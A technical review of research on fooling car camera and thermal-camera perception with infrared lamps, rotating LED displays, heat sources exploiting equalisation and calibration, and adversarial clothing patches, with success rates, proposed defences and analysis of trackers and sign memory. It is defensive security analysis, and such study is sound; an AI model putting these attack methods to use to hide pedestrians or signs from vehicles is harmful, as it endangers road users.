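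Zimmer and colleagues used a small hobbyist camera for most of these tests. They repeated one of the indoor tests with an automotive camera, and nine out of ten patterns produced the intended error.

### Rotating displays in 2026

In June 2026, Kühr and colleagues described the tests on 12 recognition models mentioned earlier. They placed a spinning blade with infrared LEDs in front of a stop sign and a German 30 km/h sign. The spinning blade looks almost transparent to a person. A camera combines the LEDs' light into a bright disc or pattern only if its exposure lasts a whole turn.

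This restricts the method to dawn, dusk, night or dim indoor places. With the 2-millisecond exposure typical of daytime driving, the blade would have to turn 500 times a second, or 30,000 times a minute. At night a camera uses longer exposures, so a much slower blade is enough.

The models differed greatly. These are the shares of images in which six of them misread or missed the stop sign when the display showed a full disc:

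| Model | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on German signs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt small, trained on German signs | 41% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt base, trained on German signs | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| VGG-16, trained on German signs | 0% | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| YOLO11, general-purpose detector | 0% | 44% | 100% | 100% |
| Faster R-CNN, general-purpose detector | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

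Most of these models recognised the sign correctly at 5 metres, but that may be too late. With a 1-second reaction time and moderate braking, a car can stop within 5 metres only if it is travelling at about 13 km/h or less.

When the researchers switched off the LEDs but kept the blade turning, nearly all the models read the signs correctly. The infrared must therefore have caused the errors, not the blade's obstruction. In five drives at up to 10 km/h in an indoor car park, the error rate for the 30 km/h sign ranged from 23% to 98% across models and runs.

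This study used the same unfiltered hobbyist sensor as most of the tests by Zimmer and colleagues. The two studies therefore provide less independent evidence about car cameras than their many models and test conditions suggest.

### Software that looks for infrared

Each research group also proposed a way to recognise its own kind of interference:

| Study | What the software looks for | Interference detected | False alarms |
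|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | A red lamp with no reflection on the road | Overall score 0.82 | Overall score 0.82 |
| Sato and colleagues | Odd colours with a fine grain | 96% by day, 92% at night | 2.7% by day, 6.7% at night |
| Zimmer and colleagues | Too many separate shapes on a sign | 98% stationary, 75% moving | 0% stationary, 3.4% moving |
| Kühr and colleagues | A purple rim around a saturated patch | 55 to 99% | 2 in about 27,000 images |

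The score of 0.82 combines detections and false alarms, and a score of 0.5 would be no better than guessing. Wang and colleagues based their check on how their camera recorded a visible lamp's reflection on a wall but not an infrared lamp's. They conclude that surfaces such as roads absorb most infrared. This can't be a general rule, because the tests by Sato and colleagues and by Zimmer and colleagues relied on infrared reflected from signs.

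The grain that Sato and colleagues look for, called speckle, is a pattern of tiny bright and dark spots. It forms when laser light waves scattered by a rough surface reinforce one another in some places and cancel in others. Light from an ordinary lamp doesn't produce strong speckle, so Zimmer and colleagues argue that the speckle check wouldn't detect their projections. Their own check counts shapes, which is harder when a sign is small and distant. They used a threshold of 22 shapes for a stationary camera and 9 for a moving one, but a car would need a rule that works for both.

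Kühr and colleagues had the fewest false alarms, but their 27,000 images amount to only 15 minutes of video at 30 images per second, and all came from their own sign tests. A street with neon signs and rear lights might cause more false alarms. Their rule applies to one sensor, so a carmaker would have to work out a new rule for each camera model.

Sato and colleagues also tested PatchCleanser, a general defence against small altered areas in an image. It covers different parts of the image in turn and checks whether the classification stays the same. This works for a photograph of a dog, which is still recognisable with one ear covered, but it works badly for speed limits because covering part of a "3" can make 35 look like 85. Averaged over clean and altered images, PatchCleanser certified a wrong answer as correct in 33.5% of cases.

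### Sunlight, night-vision lamps and lidar

The sun is the most common source of unwanted infrared. In daylight, a camera without an infrared filter can show leaves and some dark fabrics as pink or purple. Adjusting the colour of the whole image can't fully correct this, because materials that look alike to people can reflect very different amounts of infrared. A green signal with a filament bulb also emits infrared, which may make it look paler than it should.

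Infrared night-vision lamps on other cars could dazzle a camera without their drivers noticing. An oncoming lamp shines directly into the camera, so its light weakens with the square of the distance, while light reflected from a pedestrian weakens with the fourth power. The lamp can also point higher than a dipped headlamp. A colour camera without an infrared-blocking filter might therefore face the equivalent of main beams even when every visible-light headlamp is dipped. Two cars with the same active NIR system could dazzle each other's cameras, although range gating would shorten the time each camera is exposed.

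One control test suggests that such a lamp is less likely to change how software reads a sign. Zimmer and colleagues lit each sign with plain infrared before adding their patterns, and the software still read it correctly. Sato and colleagues found that random laser spots did cause errors on speed-limit signs, perhaps because a spot hides part of a number while an even light brightens the whole sign.

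Lidar can also send infrared into a camera. Some lidars work near 0.9 micrometres, where silicon camera sensors still respond weakly. Their pulses are very short and the beam usually sweeps across the scene, so a camera without an infrared filter would probably record scattered dots rather than a steady light.

Other lidars use longer wavelengths that silicon can't record but that can damage a camera. According to PetaPixel's *Lidar Lasers on Volvo SUV Fries Smartphone Camera Sensor* (2025), the owner of an iPhone 16 Pro Max filmed the roof lidar of a Volvo EX90, and coloured specks appeared in the picture because the laser had permanently damaged the sensor behind the telephoto lens. Volvo's website warns people not to point a camera directly at the lidar.

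The Autopian's *Warning Photographing Volvo's New EV Could Destroy Your Phone's Camera* explains that this lidar counts as eye-safe because it works at 1.55 micrometres, a wavelength that fluid in the eye absorbs before it reaches the retina. A camera's glass lens lets the light through and can focus it onto a tiny area of the sensor, where it presumably heats the wiring or other materials. Phone cameras normally have infrared-cut filters, but many block only the wavelengths that silicon can record and become transparent again at longer wavelengths.

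The case doesn't establish the risk to cameras on cars. TopAuto's *The luxury car feature that can destroy your smartphone's camera* attributes the damage to close-up filming and adds that other laser systems have caused it too. When the phone's owner zoomed out, the specks disappeared because the phone switched to another, undamaged sensor. The Drive's *Volvo EX90's Lidar Sensor Will Fry Your Phone's Camera* suggests that reversing cameras don't face the same threat, presumably because their lenses are shorter. The telephoto cameras that some automated cars use to read distant traffic lights may not have this protection. A useful test would expose driving cameras to lidar at the distances found in traffic, including when one car is stopped just behind another for minutes.

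### What an infrared-cut filter blocks and costs

The best evidence for the infrared-blocking filter comes from Kühr and colleagues, who photographed the same rotating display with two versions of the same sensor, one with the filter and one without. Both classifiers misclassified every image from the unfiltered sensor. The filter removed the display from the picture, and both classifiers then classified every image correctly, with an average confidence of about 93%. The filter should also block the infrared used in the other studies, including laser light inside a signal housing.

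An infrared-blocking filter can't block visible light. When Kühr and colleagues built a version of their display with coloured LEDs, blue, cyan and magenta discs caused an error in every image at every distance, although a driver could see these discs, unlike near-infrared light.

Wang et al. and Zimmer et al. both object that a filter makes a camera less sensitive at night, but neither group measured the loss. A rough calculation shows that the loss depends on the lamps. By Planck's law, a halogen filament at 3,200 K emits about three times as many photons between 0.7 and 1 micrometre as in the visible band. Silicon detects a smaller share of them at longer wavelengths, so removing the filter might double the signal in a pixel that has no colour filter. By the headlamp formula, doubling the light extends the detection range by 19 to 41%. White LEDs emit almost nothing beyond 0.75 micrometres,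 so the filter would reduce the signal very little under LED headlamps and street lamps.

Price is a weaker objection. Wang and colleagues estimate from catalogue prices that a filter costs 100 to 150 dollars, or 10 to 15% of the price of a camera. Makers of phones and webcams routinely fit such filters to much cheaper cameras. Adding filters to cars already on the road would be harder, partly because they change the colour balance of the images, so the recognition software might need retraining.

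A filter that blocks near-infrared can't protect a camera that is meant to record it. A narrow filter that passes only the wavelength of the car's own lamp keeps out most other infrared, but not light from a similar lamp on another car. Some security cameras move their infrared-blocking filter aside after dark. Doing this on a car would remove the protection at night, when most of these methods work best.

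A carmaker could instead use two cameras, a colour camera with a filter and an NIR camera. If a red signal or a patch on a sign is bright in the NIR image but absent from the filtered colour image, the software can identify it as infrared. A sensor that measures infrared separately and subtracts it from the colours, like the Sony sensor for vehicle interiors described earlier, might do something similar with one camera. None of these studies tested either arrangement, and subtraction would fail wherever infrared had saturated the colour pixels.

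Zimmer and colleagues tried to protect the sign instead, by covering it with a film that absorbs infrared, but this made the sign considerably harder to recognise in ordinary light.

### Which cars lack the filter

Public evidence about production cars is thin, and some of it is old:

| Camera or maker | Evidence | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 | The car reacted to infrared lamps | 2021 |
| Automotive camera with an OnSemi sensor, used with Apollo | It recorded infrared in tests | 2024 and 2025 |
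| Automotive camera with an OmniVision sensor | It recorded infrared after researchers removed its filter | 2024 |
| Mobileye and Mercedes | Zimmer and colleagues describe their systems as sensitive to NIR, without testing them | 2025 |
| e-con Systems STURDeCAM88 camera module | Zimmer and colleagues describe it as having no filter | 2025 |

Sato et al. and Zimmer et al. both write that the Tesla Model 3 lacks infrared-cut filters, but they rely on the 2021 test by Wang et al., who did not describe taking a camera apart. The car's reaction shows that enough infrared reached the sensor, but a weak filter could also have let through some of a strong lamp's light. Tesla began fitting newer cameras in 2023, so the result may not apply to its current cars.

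Of the two automotive cameras that Sato and colleagues tested, only one had an infrared filter, which the researchers removed. Zimmer and colleagues told Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla, Sony and OnSemi about their findings but don't report any replies. Carmakers could show which cameras detect near-infrared light by publishing how strongly each one responds at each wavelength, but Sato and colleagues say carmakers seldom disclose such details.

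## Heat sources and thermal cameras

A thermal camera's germanium lens blocks visible light and near-infrared (NIR), and its sensor responds only to heat. It therefore doesn't need an infrared-cut filter, and the lamps and lasers in the previous two sections can't dazzle it or add stripes and false colours to its picture.

Light can still change a thermal image by warming a surface. Once the surface has settled at a steady temperature,

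temperature rise = light absorbed per square metre / heat lost per square metre for each degree

In a light breeze, a surface might lose about 20 watts per square metre for each degree it is warmer than the air. If full sun delivers 800 watts per square metre and the surface absorbs 90% of it, the surface warms to about 36 °C above the air temperature. A projector that adds 50 lux to a road delivers less than 0.2 watts per square metre. That warms the road by less than 0.01 °C, well below the 0.05 °C that current sensors can register, so a projected pedestrian doesn't appear in a thermal image.

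According to *AdvDyn* (2026), printed patterns that mislead colour cameras fail against thermal cameras because they change the colour of a surface but not the heat it emits. Reflected sunlight also has little effect, because direct sunlight contains only about 1.5 watts per square metre in the thermal band, while a surface at 27 °C emits about 170. However, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) note in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* that infrared cameras working at 3 to 5 micrometres record a substantial amount of reflected sunlight by day.

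In *The Heat is On*, presented at the NDSS security conference, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that a small heat lamp, whose radiation people can't see, could make detectors that use thermal cameras miss real pedestrians and report false ones. The researchers traced the errors to how the cameras scale brightness, correct differences between pixels and focus heat through a lens.

The experiments used three cameras (the FLIR Boson, InfiRay T2S and XK-C130) and three object detectors (YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and Faster R-CNN) trained on Teledyne FLIR's thermal street images. They also included two fusion models, which combine thermal and colour images. One, DAMSDet, extracts features from each image separately and selects the more useful ones for each object. The other, a version of Faster R-CNN, takes both images as a single four-channel image.

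### How a hot object darkens a pedestrian

Most thermal cameras choose afresh for each image how to convert the sensor's readings into 256 shades of grey, a step called equalisation. In its simplest, linear form it is

I_eq = α × (I − I_min) / (I_max − I_min) × 255

Here, I is a pixel's original value, I_min and I_max are the lowest and highest values in the image, I_eq is the resulting shade, and α is a scaling factor. Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that α = 0.83 best fitted the T2S.

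Suppose that the coldest surface in a scene has a value of 7,000, a wall 7,300 and a pedestrian 7,600. The hottest object has a value of 7,800 until a vehicle with a hot exhaust arrives and raises the maximum to 13,000:

| Object | Original value | Shade before | Shade after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coldest surface | 7,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Wall | 7,300 | 79 | 11 |
| Pedestrian | 7,600 | 159 | 21 |

The pedestrian emits as much heat as before, and the sensor still records it, but the difference between the pedestrian and the wall has shrunk from 79 shades to 11. Differences within the pedestrian's image, such as between a warm face and a cooler coat, shrink by the same factor of 7.5.

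The exhaust can dim a pedestrian in the image without being near them, because the camera applies one brightness scale to the whole image. In the laboratory, Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that the pedestrian's brightness fell by up to 91%, and that the proportional drop was the same wherever the person stood.

Many thermal cameras use histogram equalisation to keep a small hot object, such as an exhaust, from using up shades needed for the rest of the scene. This method counts how many pixels have each value and gives more shades to the common values. Plateau equalisation caps the counts so that a large uniform area, such as the road, doesn't take nearly all the shades.

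Bhupathiraju and colleagues write that plateau equalisation becomes linear when no count in the histogram reaches the cap. By that rule, 19 to 32% of the images in Teledyne FLIR's dataset would be vulnerable, depending on the cap. The rule is hard to reconcile with the usual form of the method, in which a high cap gives ordinary histogram equalisation and a low one gives a nearly linear scale. The percentages are therefore doubtful, but the darkening the researchers measured doesn't depend on this explanation.

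They also simulated two other kinds of equalisation. The first adjusts each region of the image separately, and with it the detectors missed 66 to 81% of pedestrians and 31 to 46% of cars. The second splits the values at their mean and equalises each half, and with it the detectors missed 72 to 87% of pedestrians and 51 to 65% of cars.

### Shapes that remain after the heat has gone

A microbolometer's pixel readings drift as the camera warms and cools. *Thermal Image Processing via Physics-Inspired Deep Networks* (2021) notes that most low-cost models lack a way to keep the sensor at a steady temperature. These cameras therefore have to regularly estimate and subtract each pixel's error, a process called non-uniformity correction.

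One way to calibrate a thermal camera is to close a shutter in front of the sensor. Every pixel should then give the same reading, so any difference is an error. Closing the shutter briefly interrupts the video. If the interruption lasted half a second, a car at 40 km/h would travel 5.6 metres without a new thermal image.

Shutterless correction avoids the gap by using the scene itself. As the car moves, each pixel receives heat from the road, walls and other vehicles in turn, so an unusually high average suggests that the pixel reads too high. The camera updates the average with each image:

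new average = weight × latest value + (1 − weight) × previous average

Suppose the weight is 0.1 and the car stops behind a hot object that raises some pixels by 1,000. Their average rises by 410 after five updates, 650 after ten and 880 after twenty. If the camera recalibrates after ten updates, it treats the 650 as sensor error. When the object moves away, the camera keeps subtracting 650 from those pixels, which leaves a dark patch in the object's shape. The patch can last until the next calibration, usually a few minutes later.

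In tests by Bhupathiraju and colleagues, a heat source with a human outline left a dark human figure in the thermal image, which took about 25 seconds to 2 minutes to reach its full effect. The detectors classified the figure as a pedestrian even though it was darker than its surroundings. A walking figure with distinct arms and legs worked best, so the outline probably mattered more than the brightness.

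A tracker might be able to reject such a figure, because it stays on the same pixels while the rest of the scene moves. Through the 13.6-millimetre lens described earlier, a figure 118 pixels tall, the average height of pedestrians in the training images, would appear to be about 17 metres away. If the car were moving at 40 km/h, the figure would seem to be running ahead of it at the same speed. The researchers didn't test this check, and it wouldn't work while the car was standing still.

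They also did not test whether a dark patch can hide a real person. In the example above, the camera subtracts 650 from the affected pixels, and the pedestrian was only 600 above the coldest surface.

### Ghosts in a thermal lens

Hot objects can form ghosts in a thermal lens, as bright lamps do in a colour camera. A ghost appears on the opposite side of the picture's centre from its source. In an image of 640 × 512 pixels, the centre is at (320, 256). An exhaust at (500, 300) would have its ghost at

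(2 × 320 − 500, 2 × 256 − 300) = (140, 212)

The ghost is also upside down. Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that a thermal ghost keeps the outline of its source, which they attribute to round lens openings and to lens materials that scatter little heat. In a colour camera, a ghost is usually a disc or polygon, because stray light from a small lamp reaches the sensor out of focus and takes the shape of the lens opening.

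In an out-of-focus ghost, a round opening spreads each hot point into a disc. The ghost keeps the heat source's outline only if it is nearly in focus or the source is much larger in the image than those discs. A heat source close to the camera can easily be that large.

Thermal lenses depend heavily on their coatings because bare germanium reflects about 36% of the radiation at each surface, compared with 4% for ordinary glass. If a coating reduces this to 2%, a ghost image formed by two reflections has 0.04% of the source's strength. By Planck's law, the ghost image of an exhaust at 230 °C would then make a surface at 27 °C look only about 0.15 °C warmer. The sensor could detect that difference, but it would be smaller than one shade on a linear scale wide enough to include the exhaust.

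A hot object is unlikely to produce a strong ghost and severe darkening in the same image, because ghosts stand out when equalisation amplifies weak contrasts and darkening occurs when it doesn't. Bhupathiraju and colleagues describe this trade-off and used opposite settings of the Boson to study the two effects.

### Results in simulated images

To test the detectors on many scenes, the researchers added the effects they had measured to Teledyne FLIR's thermal images. They left the matching colour images unchanged. These are the strongest results:

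| Model | Pedestrian score, normal | Pedestrian score, hot object | False person after calibration | False person from ghost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.35 | Below 0.1 | 94% | 99.9% |
| YOLOv8 | 0.30 | Below 0.1 | 91% | 99.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.73 | Below 0.1 | 100% | 100% |
| DAMSDet, fusion | At least 0.94 | 0.55 | 56% | 98% |
| Faster R-CNN, fusion | At least 0.94 | 0.24 | 70% | 91% |

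The pedestrian score is average precision with a minimum overlap of one half. Bhupathiraju and colleagues summarise the effect of equalisation as a 50% drop in mean average precision (mAP) for pedestrians and a 45% drop for the fusion models. They don't explain how they calculated these figures, and the detailed results vary widely. All three thermal detectors lost at least two-thirds of their pedestrian score, though two had scored poorly even without interference.

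The study's fusion results are also inconsistent. The scores in the table come from its appendix, but the main text reports drops of 0.31 for DAMSDet and 0.80 for the combined Faster R-CNN, which would leave scores of about 0.63 and 0.14. In both versions, DAMSDet detected the darkened pedestrians much better.

An undisturbed colour image made the dark figures left by calibration less convincing, but it helped little against bright ghosts. The researchers suggest that strong thermal features overwhelm fusion models, especially DAMSDet, which they say prioritises thermal features.

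### Results on the road

Bhupathiraju and colleagues then mounted the cameras on a ground robot and a car and ran the three thermal detectors on the recorded images. In a stationary test at night without the lamp, the detectors had found a pedestrian in at least 96% of images. The table gives the range across detectors, or the lowest rate where the study reports only that:

| Error and vehicle | Boson | T2S | XK-C130 |
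|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian, car at 40 km/h | 100% | 93 to 100% | 43 to 78% |
| False pedestrian after calibration, robot at up to 10 km/h | At least 61% | At least 94% | At least 81% |
| False pedestrian after calibration, car at 40 km/h | At least 55% | At least 91% | At least 83% |

The study's headline 91% rate for false obstacles comes from the T2S, which InfiRay sells as a phone accessory. The Boson, which the researchers describe as an automotive camera, had the lowest rate.

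The Boson's 100% rate for missed pedestrians shows what happens when its equalisation responds linearly, but not how often a camera on the road enters that state. The researchers chose this setting in the stationary night tests, on which the driving tests build, to imitate a scene with widely varying temperatures. They report no such adjustment for the T2S, which did almost as badly.

The darkening also occurred in daylight. In stationary tests with the T2S and Boson, the detectors missed the pedestrian in every image, day and night. False figures were harder to create by day because warm surfaces required a stronger patch.

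Calibration produced false figures only when a heat source stayed within a few metres of the camera for some time, which is most likely when a car is stationary. The figures then persisted while the car drove 500 metres, which takes 45 seconds at 40 km/h.

The evidence for ghosts on a moving vehicle is much weaker. The researchers tested them only with the Boson on the robot, at 2.5 km/h, because the robot had to come very close to the lamp. Faster R-CNN detected a false pedestrian in 76% of images, but YOLOv5 did in only 28% and YOLOv8 in 24%.

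None of these tests measured braking. Zoox, Nuro and other developers have fitted thermal cameras to their vehicles, but the researchers didn't test those vehicles or their software. The University of Florida (2026), where several of the researchers work, emphasises the risk to autonomous robots and drones in its account of the research. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (Aaryan and Zhou, 2026), a survey of thermal attacks, lists evaluation on actual automotive systems as an open problem.

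### The sun and hot vehicles

*The Heat is On* warns that ordinary heat sources, such as sunlight, tailpipes and motorcycle exhausts, can trigger the same weaknesses. It doesn't measure how often these sources cause errors in traffic.

Darkening is probably the weakness most relevant to ordinary driving, because a hot object of any shape can cause it. In the researchers' raw images, values of 7,000 to 7,500 correspond to about 30 to 36 °C, and 9,500 to about 80 °C. The value of 13,000 in the example above would therefore correspond to a surface well above 100 °C, which is plausible for an exhaust. A camera in the bumper may be more exposed than one behind the windscreen, because it is at about the height of the exhaust pipe of the car ahead.

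The sun's disc is several hundred times as bright in the thermal band as a surface at 27 °C, although the sun adds little reflected heat to the scene. If a car drives towards a low sun on a long straight road, the disc stays on nearly the same pixels. The camera may then treat it as sensor error, which could leave a dark spot in the image when the car turns. With the 13.6-millimetre lens and 12-micrometre pixels, the spot would be at least 10 pixels wide, enough to cover half the height of a pedestrian 20 pixels tall.

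Ordinary objects seldom have a human outline, so they are less likely to be mistaken for pedestrians. Lenhard and colleagues examined nine public collections of infrared drone footage and listed lens reflections as a visible flaw in only one. But that footage mostly shows the sky and distant backgrounds, whereas a car in a queue is much closer to hot metal. Comparing detection rates in ordinary traffic with and without a hot exhaust in view would show how serious the problem is.

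### Changes to the camera's processing

Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose a remedy for each weakness. To counter darkening, the software looks for a sharp spike of very hot pixels and excludes them when setting the scale. In the example above, this returns the maximum to 7,800 and the pedestrian to a shade of 159, while the exhaust appears white.

According to the study, the method reduces the 50% drop in mean average precision (mAP) to 4%. In the study's outdoor test, Faster R-CNN detected a pedestrian standing beside the lamp in 96.3% of images at 20 metres, 98.1% at 15 metres and 100% at 10 and 5 metres. On 565 street images with ordinary heat sources, such as sunlight, the method's results were very similar to those of a well-adjusted plateau method, with a similarity score of 0.96, where 1 means identical.

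That score measures how similar the pictures are, not whether a detector still finds everyone in them. On a cold night, a distant pedestrian may be the only small group of warm pixels in the scene. If the software mistook the person for a heat source, the figure would turn uniformly white. The method might also miss a large object with many different temperatures, because it wouldn't produce a sharp spike.

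Another option is to give the detector the sensor's original values, in which the pedestrian stays at 7,600 whatever else is in view. The researchers didn't test this.

Their remedy for false figures after calibration is to count how many images in a row have raised a pixel's correction. If the count passes a limit, the camera stops updating that pixel's correction until the pixel's average falls again. This removed the false figure from a recorded test. When a pedestrian stood in front of the camera for five minutes, the updates paused for only 3.6 seconds in total, and the detector's confidence stayed at 92%.

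Real sensor drift can also rise steadily, for example while a camera warms up after the car starts, so pausing the updates could leave a real error in place. The researchers also didn't test a changing heat source, such as a line of passing exhausts. A shutter should avoid the weakness altogether because it hides the scene during calibration, but the researchers consider shutters poorly suited to moving vehicles.

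The software removes ghosts by finding very hot areas and darkening the pixels on the opposite side of the image's centre. This removed every ghost in the researchers' tests. People are too cool to produce noticeable ghosts, so the software doesn't treat them as heat sources.

Software that darkens the area where it predicts a ghost could also hide a real pedestrian standing there. If a lorry's exhaust appears on the right of the image, for example, the software could darken someone on the left, where it predicts the ghost. Subtracting only the ghost's expected strength would be safer than suppressing the whole area, but would require accurate measurements of each lens. A lens hood can also reduce reflections, but it narrows the view.

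The researchers reported the weaknesses to the cameras' makers and were still waiting for a response when they wrote the study.

### Patterns worn on clothing

People can also change how they appear in a thermal image. Aaryan and Zhou describe a 2021 study in which a board of small light bulbs lowered a detector's average precision for pedestrians by 34.5%. Later studies use cold or insulating patches, which need no power.

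Covering the whole body with insulation has only a weak effect, probably because a uniformly cool figure still has a human outline. Separate cold patches instead break up the warm areas of the torso that a detector relies on. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, used a computer model of a clothed person to arrange insulating patches inside a jacket. Eight volunteers then turned on the spot 3, 5 or 7 metres from a thermal camera. These are the shares of people that the YOLOv9 detector missed in 6,000 images:

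| Clothing | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7% | 8% |
| Patches placed at random | 27% | 23% |
| Designed pattern | 80% | 77% |

The arrangement of the patches therefore mattered more than the insulation itself. How well the pattern worked also depended on the detector. Without redesign, the pattern hid people from YOLOv8 in 50% of cases and from a detector called DINO in 19%. A pattern designed against several detectors at once raised these rates to 68% and 57%.

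The jacket worked less well when the wearer's arms were crossed, and its effect fell quickly beyond 8 metres. In air above 30 °C, the patches approached body temperature and the pattern faded.

Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal Topology Collapse*, designed one pattern of cold patches for use on different people. At distances of 4.8 to 8.4 metres, the YOLOv3 detector missed the wearer in 92.59% of cases. The miss rate was 100% up to 6 metres and 85% at 8.4 metres. The whole outdoor test had only 232 images, too few to justify reporting two decimal places.

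These distances limit the danger on the road. With a 1-second reaction and moderate braking, a car can stop within 8 metres only if it is going about 19 km/h or less. A faster car has to detect the person from farther away, where the patterns work less well. However, the range depends on the camera, because a longer lens makes the pattern larger in the image. The patterns could also matter at low speed, or when someone steps out just in front of a car.

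Both groups trained detectors on altered images to try to make them more resistant to attack. In simulations by Zhu and colleagues, the best of nine defences reduced the attack's success rate only from 86% to 75%. Hu and colleagues reduced the success rate of their attack from 86% to 28%, or to 37% when they redesigned the pattern to fool the retrained detector.

The training mix may explain much of the difference. Zhu and colleagues used one altered image for every nine normal ones, because a larger share of altered images lowered the detector's average precision on normal images by more than 10%. Hu and colleagues mixed altered and normal images at a ratio of 5 to 1, but did not report how well the retrained detector found people in ordinary clothes. A carmaker would need that figure, since almost every pedestrian wears ordinary clothes.

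The choice of detector may also help. In simulations on the same street images, Hu and colleagues' patterns hid 90% of pedestrians from Faster R-CNN but only 20% from DETR, a detector that compares all parts of an image with one another. DETR's advantage was smaller on other datasets, and the patterns hid 62% of pedestrians from it on a dataset of night scenes.

Adding a colour camera doesn't solve the problem if the clothing misleads both cameras. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, made clothes with printed areas for the colour camera and separate metallic areas that look cold to the thermal camera. They filmed five volunteers at distances of 2 to 15 metres and collected 5,220 pairs of images. The table shows the share of people each model missed:

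| Model | Ordinary clothes | Random pattern | Designed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion of the images | 15% | 16% | 74% |
| Fusion of features within the network | 20% | 22% | 77% |
| Fusion of the final detections | 15% | 15% | 79% |
| Colour only | 9% | 9% | 61% |
| Thermal only | 12% | 10% | 64% |

The average success rate for the designed patterns was 71%, compared with 99.6% in simulation. The fusion models did worse than the single-camera ones, but this doesn't show that fusion itself is harmful, because the researchers designed a separate pattern for each type of model and the fusion models also missed more people in ordinary clothes. Eight defences, including retraining on altered images, left success rates of at least 70%.

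## From a wrong image to the car's decision

The detectors that missed people in patterned clothing judged one image, or one pair of images, at a time, whereas a car acts on information gathered over a longer period. In *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, a review of 48 studies, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) point out that each stage of the driving software relies on the output of the one before, so an error in an image can affect every later stage, including braking. The error can also be corrected before the car acts if earlier images, a map or another sensor contradict it.

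### How a tracker handles bad images

After predicting an object's position, a tracker corrects the prediction with what the detector reports. In its simplest form,

new estimate = prediction + gain × (measurement − prediction)

where the gain is a number between 0 and 1. In the scratched-lens simulations described earlier, a car 50 metres ahead could seem only 34 metres away. If the true gap stays at 50 metres and the gain is 0.2, one such image moves the estimate to 46.8 metres, and it starts to recover with the next good image. Ten bad images in a row move it to 35.7 metres. Many trackers also discard any measurement that lies too far from the prediction, which stops a sudden jump but not a slow drift.

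If the tracker deletes a known object after N misses in a row, and each image has the same independent chance p of a miss, the average number of images until that happens is

(1/p^N − 1) / (1 − p)

For a limit of ten misses, at 30 images per second, this gives:

| Share of images with a miss | Average time until the tracker drops the object |
|---|---|
| 30% | 2.2 hours |
| 50% | 68 seconds |
| 70% | 3.8 seconds |
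| 90% | 0.6 seconds |

Interference that hides a pedestrian in half of all images may therefore have almost no effect on the car, while interference that hides them in 90% of images makes the tracker lose them almost at once. Real misses tend to occur in consecutive images, because glare lasts as long as the car faces the sun, so a tracker would usually lose the object sooner than the table shows.

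A tracker that kept unseen objects for longer would bridge longer gaps, but it would also keep false objects for longer, and its predictions become less accurate with time. If the car ahead brakes at 5 metres per second squared just as it vanishes from the images, a tracker that assumes constant speed places it 2.5 metres too far away after one second and 22.5 metres too far after three. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports that trackers typically drop an unseen object within about 3 seconds.

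### Altered signs and production cars

A traffic sign doesn't move, so software can keep it in memory much longer than a moving object. Wang, Xie and colleagues found such a memory while testing whether altered signs could fool production cars. They borrowed or rented four cars from model years 2023 and 2024. To protect the makers, they say only that the four are among five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

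Researchers tried three published methods of hiding a sign with printed patches. Nobody outside the companies knows how the cars' software works, so they designed each pattern on two public object detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and hoped it would also work on the cars. The three methods, two detectors and five pairings of car and sign made 30 combinations, and they tested each in three drives. A sign counted as hidden if the car's display didn't show it when the driver needed it.

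They also tested the cars' memory. With the car standing still, they showed it a normal sign for 1 or 3 seconds, took the sign away, waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and drove past where the sign had stood.

| Car | Sign | Combinations that hid the sign | Remembered the sign for 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| 2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| 2 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 3 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
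| 4 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Two of the 30 combinations worked, a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original studies when their patterns were tested on an unfamiliar detector. The two successful combinations worked in all three runs, but only on one car's stop-sign function. One method that had fooled a commercial car in its original study failed on all four cars here.

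Wang, Xie and colleagues tested no light-based methods, so the low rate is not direct evidence about projectors, lasers or infrared lamps. They tested on sunny afternoons at 25,000 to 30,000 lux, far brighter than the 5,000 lux at which Zimmer and colleagues' simulated infrared patterns almost stopped working.

Each combination also had only three runs, and a method that works half the time would fail all three in one case out of eight. The cars drove at only 8 km/h, the limit on the rooftop car park where the tests took place. At that speed, the software has 22 seconds to read the sign from 50 metres away, compared with 3.6 seconds at 50 km/h. The extra time gives it more chances to read the sign correctly at least once, so the tests may understate how often hiding the sign would work at normal speed.

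The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure is too high because it counts every car sold by all five brands. The researchers tested only one model from each of four of those brands, and a brand's other models may use different software.

### Why memory makes a sign harder to hide

A car with sign memory has to read the sign correctly only once. To hide the sign, interference has to succeed during every stretch of the approach that is long enough for the car to notice and store it. To create a false sign, it has to succeed during just one. If there are m such stretches, and the interference succeeds in each with an independent probability x, then

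chance of hiding a sign = x^m

chance of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − x)^m

The cars stored a sign within a second, and at normal speeds a sign stays readable for at least 2 to 5 seconds. With five stretches, the formulas give:

| Success in each stretch | Real sign hidden | False sign stored |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 80% | 33% | 99.97% |
| 90% | 59% | 99.999% |
| 99% | 95% | Almost 100% |

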